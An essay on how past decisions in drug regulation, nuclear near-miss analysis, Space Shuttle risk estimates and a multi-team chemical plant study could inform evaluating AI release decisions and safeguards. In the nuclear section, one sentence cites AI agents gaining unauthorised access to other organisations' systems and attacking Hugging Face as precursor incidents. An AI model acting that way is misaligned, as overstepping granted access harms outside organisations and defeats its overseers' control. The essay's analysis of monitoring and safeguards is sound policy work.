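Drug approvals resemble AI releases more closely than hospital care does, because a regulator approves a product on limited evidence, watches what happens, and sometimes reverses the decision. PROTECT, a European research project that the European Medicines Agency coordinated from 2009 to 2015, tested formal methods for making such decisions by applying them to drugs with a known history. Kurz (2017) reports in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* that the project recommended 13 methods and tested them in eight case studies.

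*IMI PROTECT* (Dierig, 2012) lists the first four cases as Raptiva, Ketek, Acomplia and Tysabri. Even the outcome of such a case can depend on when it is judged. *BRAT framework* (Nixon, 2013) dates Tysabri's US approval to 2004 and its suspension to 2005. The drug returned to the market in 2006, so it would have counted as a failed approval for about a year.

One re-run examined European regulators' recommendation to suspend Raptiva, a psoriasis drug they had approved in 2004. They made the recommendation in February 2009, after some patients developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. *Supplement 2 to Wave 1 Case Study Report 1:b:iii* (Phillips and Zafiropoulos, 2013) describes a one-day meeting in December 2011 at which a small group tried to repeat the decision from the regulators' position in early 2009.

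The group chose five benefits and ten harms and put each on a scale from 0 to 100. One benefit was the share of patients whose psoriasis score fell by at least 75%, which was 29.5% on Raptiva and 2.7% on placebo. The group set 100 on the scale at 60% of patients, so Raptiva scored about 49 and placebo about 4. This benefit carried roughly a quarter of the total weight, which gave Raptiva an advantage of about 11 points over placebo.

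Across all 15 effects, Raptiva scored 51 points and placebo 31. The group reached the opposite verdict to the regulators, even though its members all knew that the drug had been withdrawn. One member was the doctor responsible for Raptiva's safety at the manufacturer when regulators suspended it, which may have influenced the weights.

The result depended mainly on the group's judgement that avoiding five cases of PML was worth half as much as raising the share of patients with that large improvement from zero to 60%. Some members disagreed. If the two had equal weight, Raptiva would score 43 and placebo 42, and any more weight on PML would favour placebo.

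Phillips and Zafiropoulos could not tell whether the regulators had used different weights or different evidence. The public documents did not show which effects the regulators had considered relevant, and their judgements from 2009 were "not recoverable". The project's own records also differ on the number of PML cases, with three in the group's model and four in the project's later summary.

That summary, PROTECT's *What are the key messages?*, reports that a second method applied to the same data gave a different result from the first, and that the overall conclusions were not consistent with the 2009 decision. It suggests that newer competing drugs, which the exercise left out, probably influenced the regulators. It also warns that adding up weighted effects can give too little importance to rare, serious harms, which are usually why drugs leave the market. AI frameworks exist mainly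 to address such harms, so a scorecard that averages many criteria could have the same fault.

Regulators approved the weight-loss drug Acomplia (rimonabant) in 2006 and withdrew it in January 2009 because of psychological side effects, including suicide. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that here too, small changes in the weights given to benefits and risks could change whether the drug or placebo came out ahead. The drug's lead over placebo was more secure with weights from "laymen", who were statisticians on the team. The researchers work for Sanofi, which made the drug.

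According to Kurz, these exercises had no immediate effect on how regulators weigh benefits and risks. Another part of PROTECT changed practice much faster. Researchers used well-known harms to test ways of spotting side effects in doctors' and patients' reports. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency changed the regular monitoring reports it produces on more than 1,500 substances, and early results showed fewer false alarms and more confirmed problems.

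The difference suggests that AI companies might gain most from using past incidents to test monitoring systems, because testers can check whether a system would have raised an alarm about something that actually happened. Past cases are much less useful for settling whether a company struck the right balance, especially if it never wrote down how heavily it weighed each risk. PROTECT could not reconstruct drug regulators' reasoning two years later, even though the regulators had compulsory trials, published assessments and a product whose chemistry did not change.

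### Near misses at nuclear reactors

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for regulators to judge a plant by them. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which studies precursors instead. A precursor is a near miss or fault that removes some of the protection against an accident.

The programme measures each precursor by its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. Analysts start with a model of the known ways an accident could unfold at the plant. They treat the equipment that failed as certain to fail, keep the normal failure rates for everything else, and recalculate the chance of core damage.

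In a simplified example, a reactor has lost power from the grid and has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, workers have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. If the generators fail independently, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator had already broken, the probability would be 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 200. The event would get this score even if the other generator worked and the core was not damaged.

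For a lasting fault, such as corrosion, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

One of the most serious precursors occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, and no radioactive coolant escaped through the hole. In 2004 the NRC estimated that this damage and other faults at the plant had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

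By this measure the plant had been lucky, which a record of outcomes alone would not show. The NRC had already ordered tighter inspections of reactor lids in 2003, before the analysis was ready, so the number was not what alerted the agency to the problem. The programme is most useful for ranking faults that look harmless and for showing which kinds keep recurring.

Davis-Besse also shows that a company can give its regulator a false account even when reporting is compulsory. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, but let it run until February 2002. The owner later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

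There have been many possible precursors to an AI catastrophe, such as Claude's unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But there is no agreed model of the steps from such an event to a catastrophe, with a failure rate for each remaining safeguard. If three independent safeguards remained, and each had between a 1% and a 50% chance of failing, the probability of the event leading to a catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 8.

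Developers could still borrow the way of counting by recording which safeguards failed and which held in each incident, without multiplying anything. This would need a rule about what companies must report.

### The first Space Shuttle flights

NASA's risk estimates for the Space Shuttle changed more than those in any other case here. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety analysts looked back and put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 10.

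Analysts estimated the risk of early Space Shuttle flights by taking their risk model of the late Shuttle and removing the improvements NASA had made over three decades. This restored weaknesses that no one had fully understood when the early Shuttle flew. Using the same method, they estimated that the risk had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the final flights.

Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, so NASA had 24 successes to look back on beforehand. The chance of that record depends on the risk per flight:

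| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The clean record was little help in choosing between the managers' figure and the engineers', although the two differed by a factor of a thousand. It was some evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, but not enough to rule that out. AI companies that cite years without a catastrophe as evidence of safety have the same problem.

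The later estimate is better informed, but reviewers should not judge people in 1981 by it. NASA learned about some of the dangers only because it lost Challenger and then Columbia. But engineers had seen damage to the booster seals before the Challenger accident, and foam had struck Shuttles before it fatally damaged Columbia. A fair review would blame NASA for how it treated those warnings.

The exercise came too late to make the early flights safer. It is mainly useful for new spacecraft, because it suggests that their first flights may be much more dangerous than a model of the finished design indicates. The lesson applies only loosely to AI, because the Shuttle became safer as NASA found and fixed faults in the same basic machine, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months with one that has new abilities.

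### Several teams, one chemical plant

When accidents are rare, it is also hard to tell how well experts estimate their probability. A European project called ASSURANCE, which ran from the late 1990s until about 2001, tested whether experts at least agree with each other. Seven teams separately assessed the same ammonia storage plant.

The teams followed the usual steps of identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often each accident would happen and how far the ammonia would spread, and combining these estimates into a level of risk for people nearby. Their estimates differed widely, by a factor of a thousand or more for the frequency of some accidents.

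Such a gap can reverse a decision. If one team puts the yearly chance of a fatal leak at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, the plant would have to close under a legal limit of 1 in a million on the first estimate but could stay open on the second. A planner who hired only one team wouldn't know that the other team's estimate would lead to the opposite decision.

The project's organisers could not tell which team was right, because the plant had not had the accidents in question. By comparing the teams' work at each step, they found that the results differed partly because the teams used different failure data and made different assumptions about how a leak would develop. An official who knows this can ask for the assumptions behind a figure, or specify them in advance.

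Of all these exercises, ASSURANCE would be the easiest to copy for AI. It needs only one well-documented case, with no history of accidents or agreed definition of a bad launch. Several teams could each use the same system card, test results and framework to estimate a model's risk and recommend whether to release it. They should record their answers after every step, before discussing them with other teams. If the teams disagreed, the organisers could see whether they had imagined different threats, interpreted the same test differently, or accepted different levels of risk.
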